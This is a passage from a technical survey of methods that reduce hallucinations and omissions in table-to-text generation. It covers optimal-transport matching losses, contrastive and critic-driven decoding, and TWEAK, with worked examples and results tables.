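The distance is 0 for identical words and 1 for words whose vectors are at right angles. If $U_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from table noun $i$ to text noun $j$, the loss is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \min_{U \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} U_{ij}\,d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j), \qquad \sum_j U_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i U_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{m}$$

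The two conditions require every table noun to send out all its mass and every text noun to receive its full share. Wang and colleagues match only nouns because nouns usually carry more information than other words and a shorter list takes less computation.

Suppose the table's nouns are "Dahlquist", "Seattle" and "drummer", and any two different words are 0.8 apart. For the faithful text "Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle", each noun's third of the mass moves to the identical noun, a distance of 0, so the loss is 0.

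Now add an extra noun, as in "Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm from Seattle". Each of the four text nouns needs a mass of 1/4, but each table noun has 1/3 to send. It gives 1/4 to its own copy and has 1/12 left over, which has to go to "Silkworm":

| From the table | Dahlquist | drummer | Silkworm | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlquist | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| drummer | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
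| Seattle | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

A quarter of the total mass travels a distance of 0.8, so the loss is 0.20.

The sentence "Dahlquist was a drummer" omits "Seattle". Its two nouns have a weight of 1/2 each, but their copies in the table have only 1/3 each. The difference is filled by moving the 1/3 weight on "Seattle" a distance of 0.8, so the loss is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

The loss penalises both unsupported additions and omissions because the transport plan must include every noun in the text and the table. A noun added to the text has to receive mass from table words it doesn't match, and a table noun left out of the text has to send its mass to text words it doesn't match.

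### How the loss reaches the network

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the network's settings, but choosing a word is all or nothing. A small change in probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same. The solution comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Learning via Optimal Transport*, who developed the transport loss for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Their method, soft-argmax, replaces the chosen word with a weighted average of all the word vectors:

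$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \sum_{w} \text{softmax}(\mathbf{v}_t/\tau)_w\,\mathbf{e}_w$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_t$ holds the decoder's scores for every word in the vocabulary, and $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the vector of word $w$. The constant $\tau$, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the most probable word. For example, if the decoder gives "drummer" a probability of 0.7 and "singer" 0.3, setting $\tau$ to 0.5 changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.16. A small increase in the probability of "drummer" moves the average vector closer to the table's noun and slightly lowers the loss, which gives training a direction in which to adjust the network.

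The program also has to find the optimal plan for every training pair. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023) point out in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* that standard linear programming software can solve this problem, but the exact solution is hard to build into a neural network because it isn't differentiable. Wang and colleagues describe exact minimisation as computationally intractable in general, which overstates the difficulty for short lists of words.

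Wang and colleagues instead use an approximation called IPOT (inexact proximal point method for optimal transport). It starts with equal values for all pairs of words. In each round, it multiplies each pair's value by $e^{-d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the pair's distance and $\beta$ is a constant, and then rescales the rows and columns towards their required totals. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplication leaves a pair at distance 0 unchanged and reduces a pair at distance 0.8 to about a fifth of its value. In the faithful three-noun example, each wrong pair has less than 1% of the value of a correct pair after three rounds.

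*A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance* (2018) introduced IPOT and reports that it converges to the exact answer even with one rescaling step per round. Chen and colleagues chose IPOT over the better-known Sinkhorn algorithm, whose results depended heavily on one setting.

Neither the transport loss nor its approximation depends on word order, so "Seattle a drummer from was Dahlquist" also has a loss of 0. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the likelihood loss, which trains the model to write sentences. Wang and colleagues train for about 20,000 steps without the transport loss and then for about 10,000 steps with it.

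*Improving Text Generation with Student-Forcing Optimal Transport* (2020) points out that Chen and colleagues computed their loss while the decoder was given the preceding words of the reference, not its own. Wang and colleagues follow the same approach, so this is probably true of their loss too. If so, the loss is never computed on a complete text that the model wrote by itself. For example, the decoder has already been given "in the Seattle band" when it predicts the next word, so a band name is likely to follow whatever the table contains.

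### Errors that cost little

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so replacing one city with another may cost little. Suppose that "Seattle" and "Chicago" are 0.2 apart and all other pairs of different words are still 0.8 apart:

| Text | Error | Transport loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle | None | 0 |
| Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm from Seattle | Addition | 0.20 |
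| Dahlquist was a drummer | Omission | 0.27 |
| Dahlquist was a drummer from Chicago | Wrong value | 0.07 |
| Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm | Addition and omission | 0.27 |

Naming the wrong city adds only a quarter as much to the loss as leaving the city out. A model that can't determine the birthplace would therefore lower this loss by guessing a city, much as it can raise its BLEU score by guessing a profession. Swapping two table values, such as the places of birth and death, adds nothing to the loss because the text still has the same nouns. PARENT-T has the same weakness.

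The last row shows a less obvious problem. The text that omits Seattle has a loss of 0.27, and adding Silkworm doesn't increase it. If all different nouns are a distance $d$ apart, no noun is repeated, and the table and text have $k$ nouns in common, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = d\left(1 - \frac{k}{\max(n,m)}\right)$$

An unsupported noun raises the loss only if the text already has at least as many nouns as the table. For a WikiBio infobox with 20 nouns and a sentence that uses five of them, the loss is 0.60 when $d = 0.8$. Adding a sixth noun lowers the loss to 0.56 if the noun is in the table, but leaves it at 0.60 if the noun is unsupported. On this kind of data, the loss would mostly reward covering more of the table and do little to discourage additions.

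The matching loss rewards text that covers more of the table, which conflicts with content selection, as the reconstruction loss does. For example, the matching loss would fall if Frank Lino's biography mentioned the surveillance photo listed in his table. WikiPerson suits the method better because its reference texts cover almost every table record.

### Results on WikiPerson

Wang and colleagues trained a Transformer on WikiPerson and added the components in stages. "Smaller embeddings" means that they split the table of word vectors into two smaller matrices, which cut the model from 98.9 million parameters to 45.9 million:

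| Model | BLEU | PARENT | PARENT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without copying | 24.49 | 48.31 | 49.89 |
| With copying | 24.57 | 51.87 | 54.29 |
| With copying and smaller embeddings | 25.07 | 51.76 | 54.36 |
| The same, with the embedding loss | 23.86 | 52.72 | 55.30 |
| The same, with transport on all words | 24.64 | 52.77 | 55.46 |
| The same, with transport on nouns | 25.29 | 52.74 | 55.80 |
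| The same, with transport on nouns and the embedding loss | 24.56 | 53.06 | 56.10 |

An ordinary copy mechanism raised PARENT-T by 4.4 points, much more than the further 1.7 points from adding the two new losses together. Separately, the embedding loss added 0.9 points and the transport loss on nouns added 1.4, so their effects partly overlap. Applying the transport loss only to nouns scored slightly better on PARENT-T than applying it to all words, but not on PARENT.

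BLEU fell from 25.07 to 24.56 when both losses were used. The embedding loss seems to be responsible, because using only the transport loss on nouns raised BLEU slightly. The half-point drop matters little because the references are so noisy.

The rise in PARENT-T is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because the score rewards words that also occur in the table and the transport loss trains the model to produce such words. A model could improve on both by listing more table nouns, even if it used them wrongly. PARENT rose by 1.3 points, but part of its recall rewards table coverage in the same way.

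The human evaluation doesn't depend on a formula for word overlap. Twenty trained raters took part, and the researchers sampled 100 outputs from each model. The raters listed the entities in each text and compared them with the table. This resembles the automatic metric in *Describing a Knowledge Base*, which extracts a table from the generated text and compares it with the original. Precision is the share of the text's entities that are in the table, and recall is the share of the table's entities that are in the text:

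| Model | PARENT-T | Human precision | Human recall | Fluency (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder-decoder | 44.55 | 70.3 | 60.8 | 2.86 |
| Structure-aware model | 48.47 | 75.2 | 61.7 | 2.92 |
| Copying model | 52.62 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 3.03 |
| Copying model with attention between records | 54.22 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 2.98 |
| Transformer with copying and both losses | 56.10 | 79.8 | 65.3 | 3.01 |

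The new model's precision and recall were each 3.2 points higher than the best baseline's, and its fluency was about the same. About one in five entities in its output still wasn't in the table. Raters also found much lower recall than the PARENT-T score of 85.2, probably in part because PARENT-T gives credit for a value when only some of its words appear.

The human evaluation can't show how much the losses contributed, because all four baselines are recurrent networks and the raters didn't see outputs from a Transformer with copying but without the losses. That Transformer scored 54.29 on PARENT-T, about the same as the best baseline, so some of the improvement in human-rated precision and recall could come from the Transformer itself.

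Liu and colleagues raised PARENT more with augmented plans, from 51.86 to 54.78 in a Transformer with similar settings. The matching losses and smaller embeddings together raised it from 51.87 to 53.06. However, the plans lowered BLEU far more, from 24.63 to 14.56.

### Numbers that a noun loss misses

Wang and colleagues illustrate their model with its description of the physicist William Edward Ayrton. The description covers all nine records in the table, including his daughter and his burial place, while each of the four baselines omits at least one. But it also says that he "was elected a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1901", although the table gives no year for the fellowship. Wang and colleagues write that the model adds almost no extra information. *Sketch and Refine* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reprints the same text and marks "in 1901" as a hallucination.

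Two of the baselines also generated an unsupported year, 1902 in one case and 1889 in the other. The models seem to have learned that a year usually follows this phrase.

Matching nouns probably couldn't have prevented this. NLTK, which extracts the nouns, normally puts numbers written as digits in a separate class, so "1901" would have no mass. Matching all words might not help much either. The table gives 1908 as the year Ayrton died, and if the vectors for the two years are similar, moving mass from one to the other adds little to the loss.

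The paper also undercounts omissions in a harder example, the table for the footballer Émile Mbouh. It lists eight of the table's 22 records as missing from the new model's output, compared with at least 13 for each baseline. But the output also leaves out his 46 matches and 2 goals for Cameroon, so the correct count is ten. The output names two leagues that aren't in the table and puts the club Liaoning Whowin in both.

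### A retest with a different result

Changyou Chen, one of the researchers behind the matching losses, also worked on a second test on WikiPerson. In *Semantic Matching for Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary transport is too strict because it requires every word to be matched, even words with no counterpart on the other side. Their method, SEPAM, matches only the table's key words with the nouns in the text. It sets an infinite penalty for pairing a key word with any other word, and no penalty for pairing the remaining words with one another.

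| Model | BLEU | PARENT | PARENT precision | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.48 | 52.60 | 63.20 | 47.90 |
| With ordinary transport | 23.87 | 51.81 | 60.65 | 48.87 |
| With SEPAM | 24.06 | 53.16 | 62.99 | 48.81 |

Ordinary transport lowered PARENT by 0.8 points, whereas transport on all words had raised it by 1.0 in the earlier experiments. SEPAM, which is closer to the version that matches nouns, raised PARENT by only 0.6 points. The plain Transformers in the two papers differ by more than that (51.87 with copying in the first paper, 52.60 in the second), so differences in implementation affect the score as much as the loss does.

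Both kinds of transport raised recall by about one point, but neither raised precision, and ordinary transport lowered it by 2.6 points. By this measure, the losses made the model cover more of the table but didn't reduce unsupported content. The simplified formula predicts this pattern when a text has fewer nouns than its table, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Their example output shows the same thing. The table for the footballer Xia Jin lists three clubs and his birthplace, Chongqing. Without a matching loss, the Transformer gave his birthplace as Guizhou and merged the names of two clubs into "Guizhou Dangdai Lifan F.C.". With ordinary transport, it got the birthplace and all three clubs right but invented transfers in 2011, 2012 and 2013. SEPAM removed the invented dates. Zhang and colleagues say its text contains almost no extra information, but it still assigns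 the clubs to leagues and gives an order of transfers, neither of which is in the table.

### Matching only what the reference selects

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *TableGPT*, object to the assumption that a text should cover its whole table. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50 to 500 infoboxes about people, books or songs, each paired with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. Their transport loss includes only table words that also appear in the reference. In Lino's case, the loss would exclude the photo caption, so the model could omit it without a penalty.

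This resolves the conflict with content selection but loses much of the protection against additions. "Silkworm" isn't in Dahlquist's table, so it doesn't enter the loss either. The loss can still discourage a wrong value, such as an incorrect birth year, where the reference uses a word from the table.

Gong and colleagues tested the loss by removing it from the full system, which is also trained to predict the attribute of each table value. Across the three domains and four training-set sizes, the loss raised BLEU by about 0.5 points on average. The largest gain was 2.0 points, for books with 200 training examples. But with 500 examples, the system scored higher on books without the loss (42.2 versus 41.6).

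BLEU doesn't measure faithfulness, and the human evaluation tested only the full system, comparing it with an earlier GPT-2 model. For biographies, with 100 training examples, the number of contradicted or unsupported facts per text fell from 0.96 with the earlier model to 0.60 with the full system. The differences for books and songs were small. Because the two systems also differ in how they copy values and represent the table, these results don't isolate the effect of matching either.

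*JointGT* (2021) applies the transport loss before fine-tuning. The model first trains on 7 million pairs of Wikipedia texts and graphs of related facts, and one of its three tasks is to match the vectors of the graph's entities and relations with those of the words. Leaving out this task lowered BLEU on WebNLG from 65.92 to 65.03. Leaving out the task of restoring masked words in the text lowered it more, to 64.22.

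Full matching makes sense for WebNLG, but the pretraining graphs average 27.2 triples and their texts only 20.2 words, so most texts can't express everything in their graph. Human raters judging whether WebNLG texts clearly described their graphs preferred *JointGT* in 26.3% of cases and ordinary BART in 16.0%, with ties in the rest. *JointGT* also uses a different encoder and two other pretraining tasks, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to optimal transport.

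### Allowing unmatched words

A better formula might allow omissions while still penalising additions. Arase and colleagues studied a related problem, aligning the words of two sentences when many have no counterpart. In one of their datasets, 63.8% of the words had none. Ordinary transport has to align every word, so they also tested unbalanced transport, which turns the two strict conditions into penalties. Leaving out a smoothing term, the cost is

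$$\min_{U \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j) + \tau_a D(U\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{a}) + \tau_b D(U^{\top}\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{b})$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ hold the target masses for the words on each side. $D$ measures how far the plan departs from those masses, and $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ weight the penalty for each side.

For table-to-text generation, the penalty weights $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ could differ. Let $\mathbf{a}$ belong to the table and $\mathbf{b}$ to the text. If $\tau_a$ is 0 and $\tau_b$ is very large, a table noun can send any amount of mass, including none, but every text noun must receive its share. The loss is then the average distance from each text noun to its nearest table noun. In the Dahlquist example, the loss would be 0 for "Dahlquist was a drummer", 0.07 after adding "from Chicago", and 0.27 after adding "in Silkworm". Guessing a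 city would no longer lower the loss. Intermediate values of $\tau_a$ would add some penalty for omitting table nouns.

Arase and colleagues tested alignment, not text generation, so this is only a possible use of their formula. Their results also suggest it would need tuning, because when there were no training examples, the best kind of transport depended on how many words had no counterpart. Vectors from pretrained language models also tend to be fairly similar even for unrelated words. If the distance between "Silkworm" and "drummer" were only 0.2, the penalty for adding "Silkworm" would be as small as for a wrong city. Arase and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average word vector from each word vector.

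Transport can also serve to find errors after generation. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses it to align words and detect hallucinations and omissions in translations.

### A fixed list of table words

A rule can improve coverage more than a penalty does. In *Sketch and Refine*, one network selects and orders words from the table, and a second builds the text by adding words around them but can't delete them. PARENT-T recall on WikiPerson reached 99.5, compared with 85.2 for the matching losses, while precision rose only from 43.5 to 44.9.

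The overall PARENT-T score fell from 61.3 to 60.2 when the second network could delete the chosen words, and to 54.0 without the first stage. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with the table's words.

The rule keeps those words in the text, but it doesn't control what the second network adds around them. The system's description of Ayrton omits the invented year, and the researchers consider it free of unfaithful content. But it says he "studied physics at University College London", while the table gives only the university and his occupation.

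## Checking words during decoding

Matching losses, noise tags and word labels require retraining the generator. A decoding rule changes only how the program chooses each word, not the generator's weights, so it can work with an existing model. Tian and colleagues' calibration by confidence is a mild example. Stronger rules use either a second prediction made without the table or a classifier that compares the text with the table.

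### Subtracting the prediction made without the table

If a model would write the same word without seeing the table, the word probably comes from the language prior. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model with and without its input and favours words that the input makes more likely. With a table $T$ as the input, the rule is

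$$\tilde{P}(y_t) \propto P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T)\left(\frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T)}{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. In terms of the network's raw scores, this is $(1+\alpha)$ times the score with the table minus $\alpha$ times the score without it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the text so far is "Michael Dahlquist was a" and the table gives his occupation as drummer. These are invented probabilities for three possible next words, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

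| Next word | With the table | Without the table | $\text{with}^{1.5} / \text{without}^{0.5}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singer | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| drummer | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| musician | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

An ordinary decoder that picks the most probable word would write "singer". But the table makes "drummer" seven times as likely and "singer" less likely, so the rule picks "drummer".

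The rule measures how much the table changes a word's probability, not whether the table supports the word. The word "FBI" in a photo caption in Frank Lino's infobox may have led the model to write "attorney". Suppose the infobox raised the probability of "attorney" from 0.05 to 0.40 and left "politician" at 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the odds of "attorney" over "politician" would rise from 1.3 to 3.8, so the rule would make this error more likely. The rule may also fail to distinguish a birthplace from a place of death, since the table makes both cities more likely.

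Shi and colleagues tested the rule on news summaries and questions, but not on tables. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the rule raised a factual consistency score called FactKB from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, a set of news summaries. On questions whose supporting passage had been edited to give a different answer, LLaMA's answers matched the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the rule. The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained much less. Its score rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the edited passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones.

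### Contrasting only when the model is uncertain

A correction at every word can also change words that were already right. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* therefore applies one only when the entropy $H_t$ of the next-word distribution reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H_t \ge \tau]\,\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

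With $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the two logarithms is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the input. Dividing the context-aware score by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change which word scores highest, so $\alpha = 0.5$ selects the same next word as $\lambda = 1/3$ with no threshold. The summarisation experiments used a separate language model to compute the probability without the input.

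The threshold can catch an unsupported phrase only if the model is uncertain where the phrase starts. The researchers measured BART's entropy on 500 human-written XSum summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. The average was 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported phrase and 2.39 at supported words. But common additions can have much lower entropy. In the example of the 1,000 infoboxes, the choice between adding "politician" and leaving it out has an entropy of only 0.67, so a threshold near these averages would not trigger the correction.

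The gains were small and mixed. With BART, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers trust the first score more because its classifier was trained on XSum. When they used the rule to rescore the 500 human-written summaries, it lowered BART's average score by 0.07 for both supported and unsupported words, but by 0.13 for the first word of an unsupported phrase. That first word matters most because the rest of the phrase usually follows from it.

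### Choosing what to contrast with

The contrast can also harm answers that the input supports. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) retested context-aware decoding on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, it made 7.1% of the models' otherwise correct answers wrong.

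Removing the passage also changes the prompt around it, including the instruction to use the passage. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing the full prompt with two altered ones. One has the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage, and the other has a passage from a different example. If $\ell$ is a word's log probability with the full prompt, and $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ are its log probabilities with the altered instruction and passage, the score is

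$$s = \ell + \gamma_D(\ell - \ell_D) + \gamma_E(\ell - \ell_E)$$

With $\gamma_D = 1$ and $\gamma_E = 0.5$, this gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong. A table-to-text version could compare against another person's infobox, which would keep the prompt format the same. But the method helped less when the passage lacked the answer, which is the closest case to a missing occupation. The models were supposed to reply "unknown" in these cases, and the share of such replies rose only from 44.1% to 50.0%.

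*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) presents a method that switches between a model's predictions with and without the passage. If the two nearly agree and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, and contrasts the two only when the model remains uncertain. In one example, the passage correctly names Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, and the switching rule keeps that answer where context-aware decoding answers "Richard Harris".

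But this rule has a different goal from table-to-text generation. Tao and Agrawal want the model to keep a correct answer it has memorized when a passage suggests a wrong one. A table-to-text model that used its memory instead of the table would be unfaithful.

### Multiplying in a critic's estimate

A classifier can compare the words with the table more directly. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, train a critic to estimate the probability that the text so far fits the data. Let $c = 1$ mean that it fits. By Bayes' rule,

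$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T, c{=}1) = \frac{P(c{=}1 \mid y_{\le t}, T)\,P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T)}{P(c{=}1 \mid y_{<t}, T)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so the program can ignore it. It ranks the candidates by

$$\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, T) + \lambda \log P(c{=}1 \mid y_{\le t}, T)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the critic's influence. Here is the Dahlquist example again, with invented critic estimates and the value of $\lambda$ used on WebNLG, 0.25:

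| Next word | Generator | Critic | $\text{generator} \times \text{critic}^{0.25}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| drummer | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| musician | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The critic rates "drummer" 19 times as likely to fit as "singer", and although the small $\lambda$ reduces the effect to a factor of about 2.1, that is still enough to change the choice. Unlike the contrast, a good critic would also accept "musician", which follows from "drummer".

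To save time, the critic checks only the generator's five most probable words. It is unreliable on very short texts, so its weight increases gradually over the first five tokens.

### Making wrong examples for the critic

The critic needs examples of texts that fit the data and texts that don't. Every beginning of a reference text serves as a positive example, such as "The", "The A-Rosa" and "The A-Rosa Luna". Lango and Dušek tried five ways of making negative examples. In their illustration, the data give the length of the ship A-Rosa Luna as 125,800 millimetres and its engine as an MTU Friedrichshafen:

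| Source of the error | Example labelled as not fitting |
|---|---|
| A random word at the end | The A-Rosa Luna located |
| A random word or sentence, with the text continuing after it | The Cruises Luna is |
| A likely next word from a language model without the data | The A-Rosa Luna powers |
| A likely next word from the generator | The A-Rosa Luna is supplied |
| A full text from the generator, from its first difference with the reference | The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long |

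The last example is correct, but the program labels it wrong only because the engine comes before the length in the reference. Negative examples made from the generator's own words can therefore train the critic to reject faithful paraphrases.

The generator was BART, fine-tuned on WebNLG. The researchers also tested the critics on OpenDialKG, which consists of dialogues in which each utterance has matching triples, and treated each utterance as a description of its triples. Five experts checked the outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs, counting an output as having a major hallucination if it stated a fact that the data didn't support:

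| Negative examples | WebNLG: BLEU | WebNLG: entailment | Major hallucinations | Omissions | OpenDialKG: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.1 | 0.841 | 40% | 25% | 0.748 |
| Random words | 45.5 | 0.855 | 30% | 20% | 0.796 |
| Random words and sentences | 44.9 | 0.868 | 29% | 27% | 0.754 |
| Language model's words | 45.4 | 0.859 | 29% | 23% | 0.713 |
| Generator's words | 45.4 | 0.834 | 37% | 26% | 0.739 |
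| Generator's texts | 45.6 | 0.839 | 37% | 26% | 0.712 |

The best critics reduced the share of WebNLG texts with major hallucinations by about ten percentage points without lowering BLEU much. With 100 texts, some of that difference could be chance, but the entailment scores also improved. For inputs with at least five triples, the critic trained on random words reduced major hallucinations by 20 points. The two critics trained on the generator's output helped least, possibly because some paraphrases were mislabelled.

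No kind of negative example was best on both datasets. Random words gave the largest gain on OpenDialKG, but BLEU fell from 11.7 to 9.7. Lango and Dušek say that reading the outputs didn't confirm a loss of quality, but they didn't count errors by hand on this dataset. The critic also helped with beam search, where its best version raised the WebNLG entailment score from 0.852 to 0.898.

The critic is trained on the references, so noisy references are a problem for it too. A critic trained on WikiBio, for example, would have many unsupported phrases among its positive examples. Lango and Dušek acknowledge this risk. They also say that the critic slows generation, but they give no timings.

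### Checking the likely ending

Some errors are hard to recognise until more of the sentence is there. TWEAK, from Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023) in *Think While You Write*, completes the text provisionally for each candidate word. It then ranks the candidates by

$$\log P(y_{\le t} \mid T) + \alpha\big[w_t\,h(T, y_{\le t}) + (1-w_t)\,h(T, \hat{y})\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the likely completion and $h$ estimates whether the facts support a text. The weight $w_t$ rises as the text gets longer. If five words are written and the completed text would have 20, $w_t$ is 0.25, so most of the weight is on the completion.

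One version uses an ordinary entailment classifier for $h$, with the completed text as $\hat{y}$. The other uses a verifier trained for this task, which compares each fact separately with the words so far and the words to come. To train it, Qiu and colleagues had a language model alter one fact in each WebNLG example and edit the description to match. In one example, the original fact is that Dublin is Ireland's largest city, and the altered text calls it the national capital. The verifier learns to reject this true statement because the original fact doesn't imply it.

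These are results for T5. GenWiki is another set of facts and texts, which the verifier wasn't trained on. BERTScore measures similarity to the reference using word vectors:

| Dataset | Decoding | FactKB | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | Beam search | 31.3 | 58.9 | 94.9 |
| WebNLG | TWEAK, entailment classifier | 32.7 | 51.7 | 94.2 |
| WebNLG | TWEAK, trained verifier | 33.3 | 57.3 | 94.7 |
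| GenWiki | Beam search | 14.7 | 37.3 | 91.6 |
| GenWiki | TWEAK, entailment classifier | 29.6 | 11.5 | 88.5 |
| GenWiki | TWEAK, trained verifier | 17.5 | 30.6 | 90.9 |

On WebNLG, the trained verifier raised FactKB scores by about two points with little loss of quality. These scores shouldn't be read as the percentage of faithful texts, because BART's outputs scored 18 for inputs with one fact and 43 for inputs with five to seven, even though longer inputs are harder to describe faithfully.

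TWEAK lowered quality scores more on unfamiliar data. On GenWiki and a similar dataset, TekGen, the versions with the highest FactKB scores lost an average of 2.3 points in BERTScore and 13.6 in BLEU. Qiu and colleagues report an average loss of only 0.32 points in BERTScore and an average gain of 7.17 in FactKB, but these averages combine the best result on each metric, and those results often come from different versions of TWEAK.

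Human graders compared T5's outputs for 127 WebNLG inputs. When they didn't consider the two texts similar, they preferred the one produced with the trained verifier to the one from beam search 59% of the time for faithfulness, 56% for completeness and 46% for readability. With the entailment classifier, the readability figure was only 36%. The preference for TWEAK on faithfulness is modest, and the sample is too small to establish it firmly.

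One example shows an advantage of TWEAK over simple word matching. In the data, Carnival Corporation is the parent company of Costa Crociere, but beam search reversed the relation. Both versions of TWEAK got it right.

The completions take a lot of computation. For a 20-word text, completing one candidate at every position takes $19 + 18 + \dots + 0 = 190$ extra word predictions, compared with 20 to write the text itself. The program also has to run the classifier on the completed texts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't report running times.

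### When there is no supported word to choose

All these rules can lower the probability of "singer" because "drummer" is available. But after "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the band", the next word is likely to be the name of a band, and the table doesn't contain one. The decoder would have had to avoid the phrase "in the band" before reaching the name. TWEAK has the best chance of doing this because the completion it generates would include the name.

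The critic is also limited to the generator's five most probable words, so if all five continue an unsupported claim, it can only choose the least bad one.

### Why most rules do little about omissions

A rule that checks only the words already written would not reject "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" for omitting his birthplace, because nothing in the sentence contradicts the table. In the manual evaluation, the best critics clearly reduced major hallucinations, but omissions ranged from 20% to 27% with a critic, compared with 25% without one.

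Looking ahead doesn't by itself prevent omissions. TWEAK's entailment classifier checks whether the facts imply the text, so a text that omits a fact can pass. The trained verifier also learns to accept a text that doesn't mention a fact. A program could instead check whether the completed text implies each record, but this would suit only tasks that require the text to include every record.

A contrast can reduce omissions if it uses the right comparison. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, compare the real input $x$ with a distractor, an altered input that lacks its values. They choose each word by

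$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\,L(x \mid y_{\le t})^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the estimated probability that the text describes the real input and not the distractor. Mentioning a value that only the real input contains raises $L$. For a restaurant called Fitzbillies, the ordinary model left out the food, price and customer rating, while the new rule included all three.

When the distractor lacked only the type of food, the share of E2E texts that stated the type of food rose from 88% to 100%. The share that stated whether the restaurant was family-friendly fell from 50% to 45%, so promoting one value can make the system omit another more often. These figures include only exact matches, not paraphrases.

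Checking a whole text makes omissions easier to find. Juraska and Walker's attention-based reranking does this, and on a GPU it took only 11–18% longer than reranking with handwritten rules. *Search and Learn* (2021) inserts phrases for missing values into the finished text where T5 assigns them the highest probability. Insertion is most useful when training data are scarce, because T5 then omits more values. T5 expressed 97.7% of E2E's values after training on the full dataset, but only 84.5% after training on 1% of it.

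Hard constraints can also control the structure of the text. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) forces the output to follow the order and grouping of facts in a tree-shaped input. According to the paper, a generator based on an explicit grammar can prevent hallucination entirely, but someone has to write the grammar.

### Recent models and structured input

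Much of the 2026 work on contrastive decoding uses text passages, so its gains may not carry over to tables. Merimi and colleagues did use tables, but they studied diffusion models, which generate text differently, rather than a rule for checking words. These models can use context on both sides of a gap, which might help them keep a sentence consistent with the table. In the hand-labelled ToTTo outputs, 10% of texts from LLaDA, a diffusion model, drifted off topic, compared with 40% for GPT-2 and 30% for GPT-Neo, but LLaDA is also much larger than both. MDLM, a diffusion model closer in size to the GPT models, had a lower entailment score at its best BLEU setting (0.19, compared with 0.24 for GPT-2 and 0.32 for GPT-Neo). The study therefore gives no clear evidence that diffusion itself improves faithfulness.

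Contrast and critic rules also need the probabilities of candidate words, which many commercial services don't provide. For this reason, Tao and Agrawal couldn't run their own rule or context-aware decoding on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. Open models allow such rules, but Duong and colleagues found little or no improvement on table tasks when they applied both contrast rules and the critic to fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

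## Training with rewards and with unfaithful counterexamples

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the decoder the correct words up to each point and scores only its prediction of the next one, so the decoder gets no practice continuing after its own mistakes. This problem is called exposure bias. Other training methods evaluate whole texts. Some reward the model when a text it writes scores highly. Others pair a good text with a corrupted one and train the model to prefer the good one.

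### PARENT as a reward

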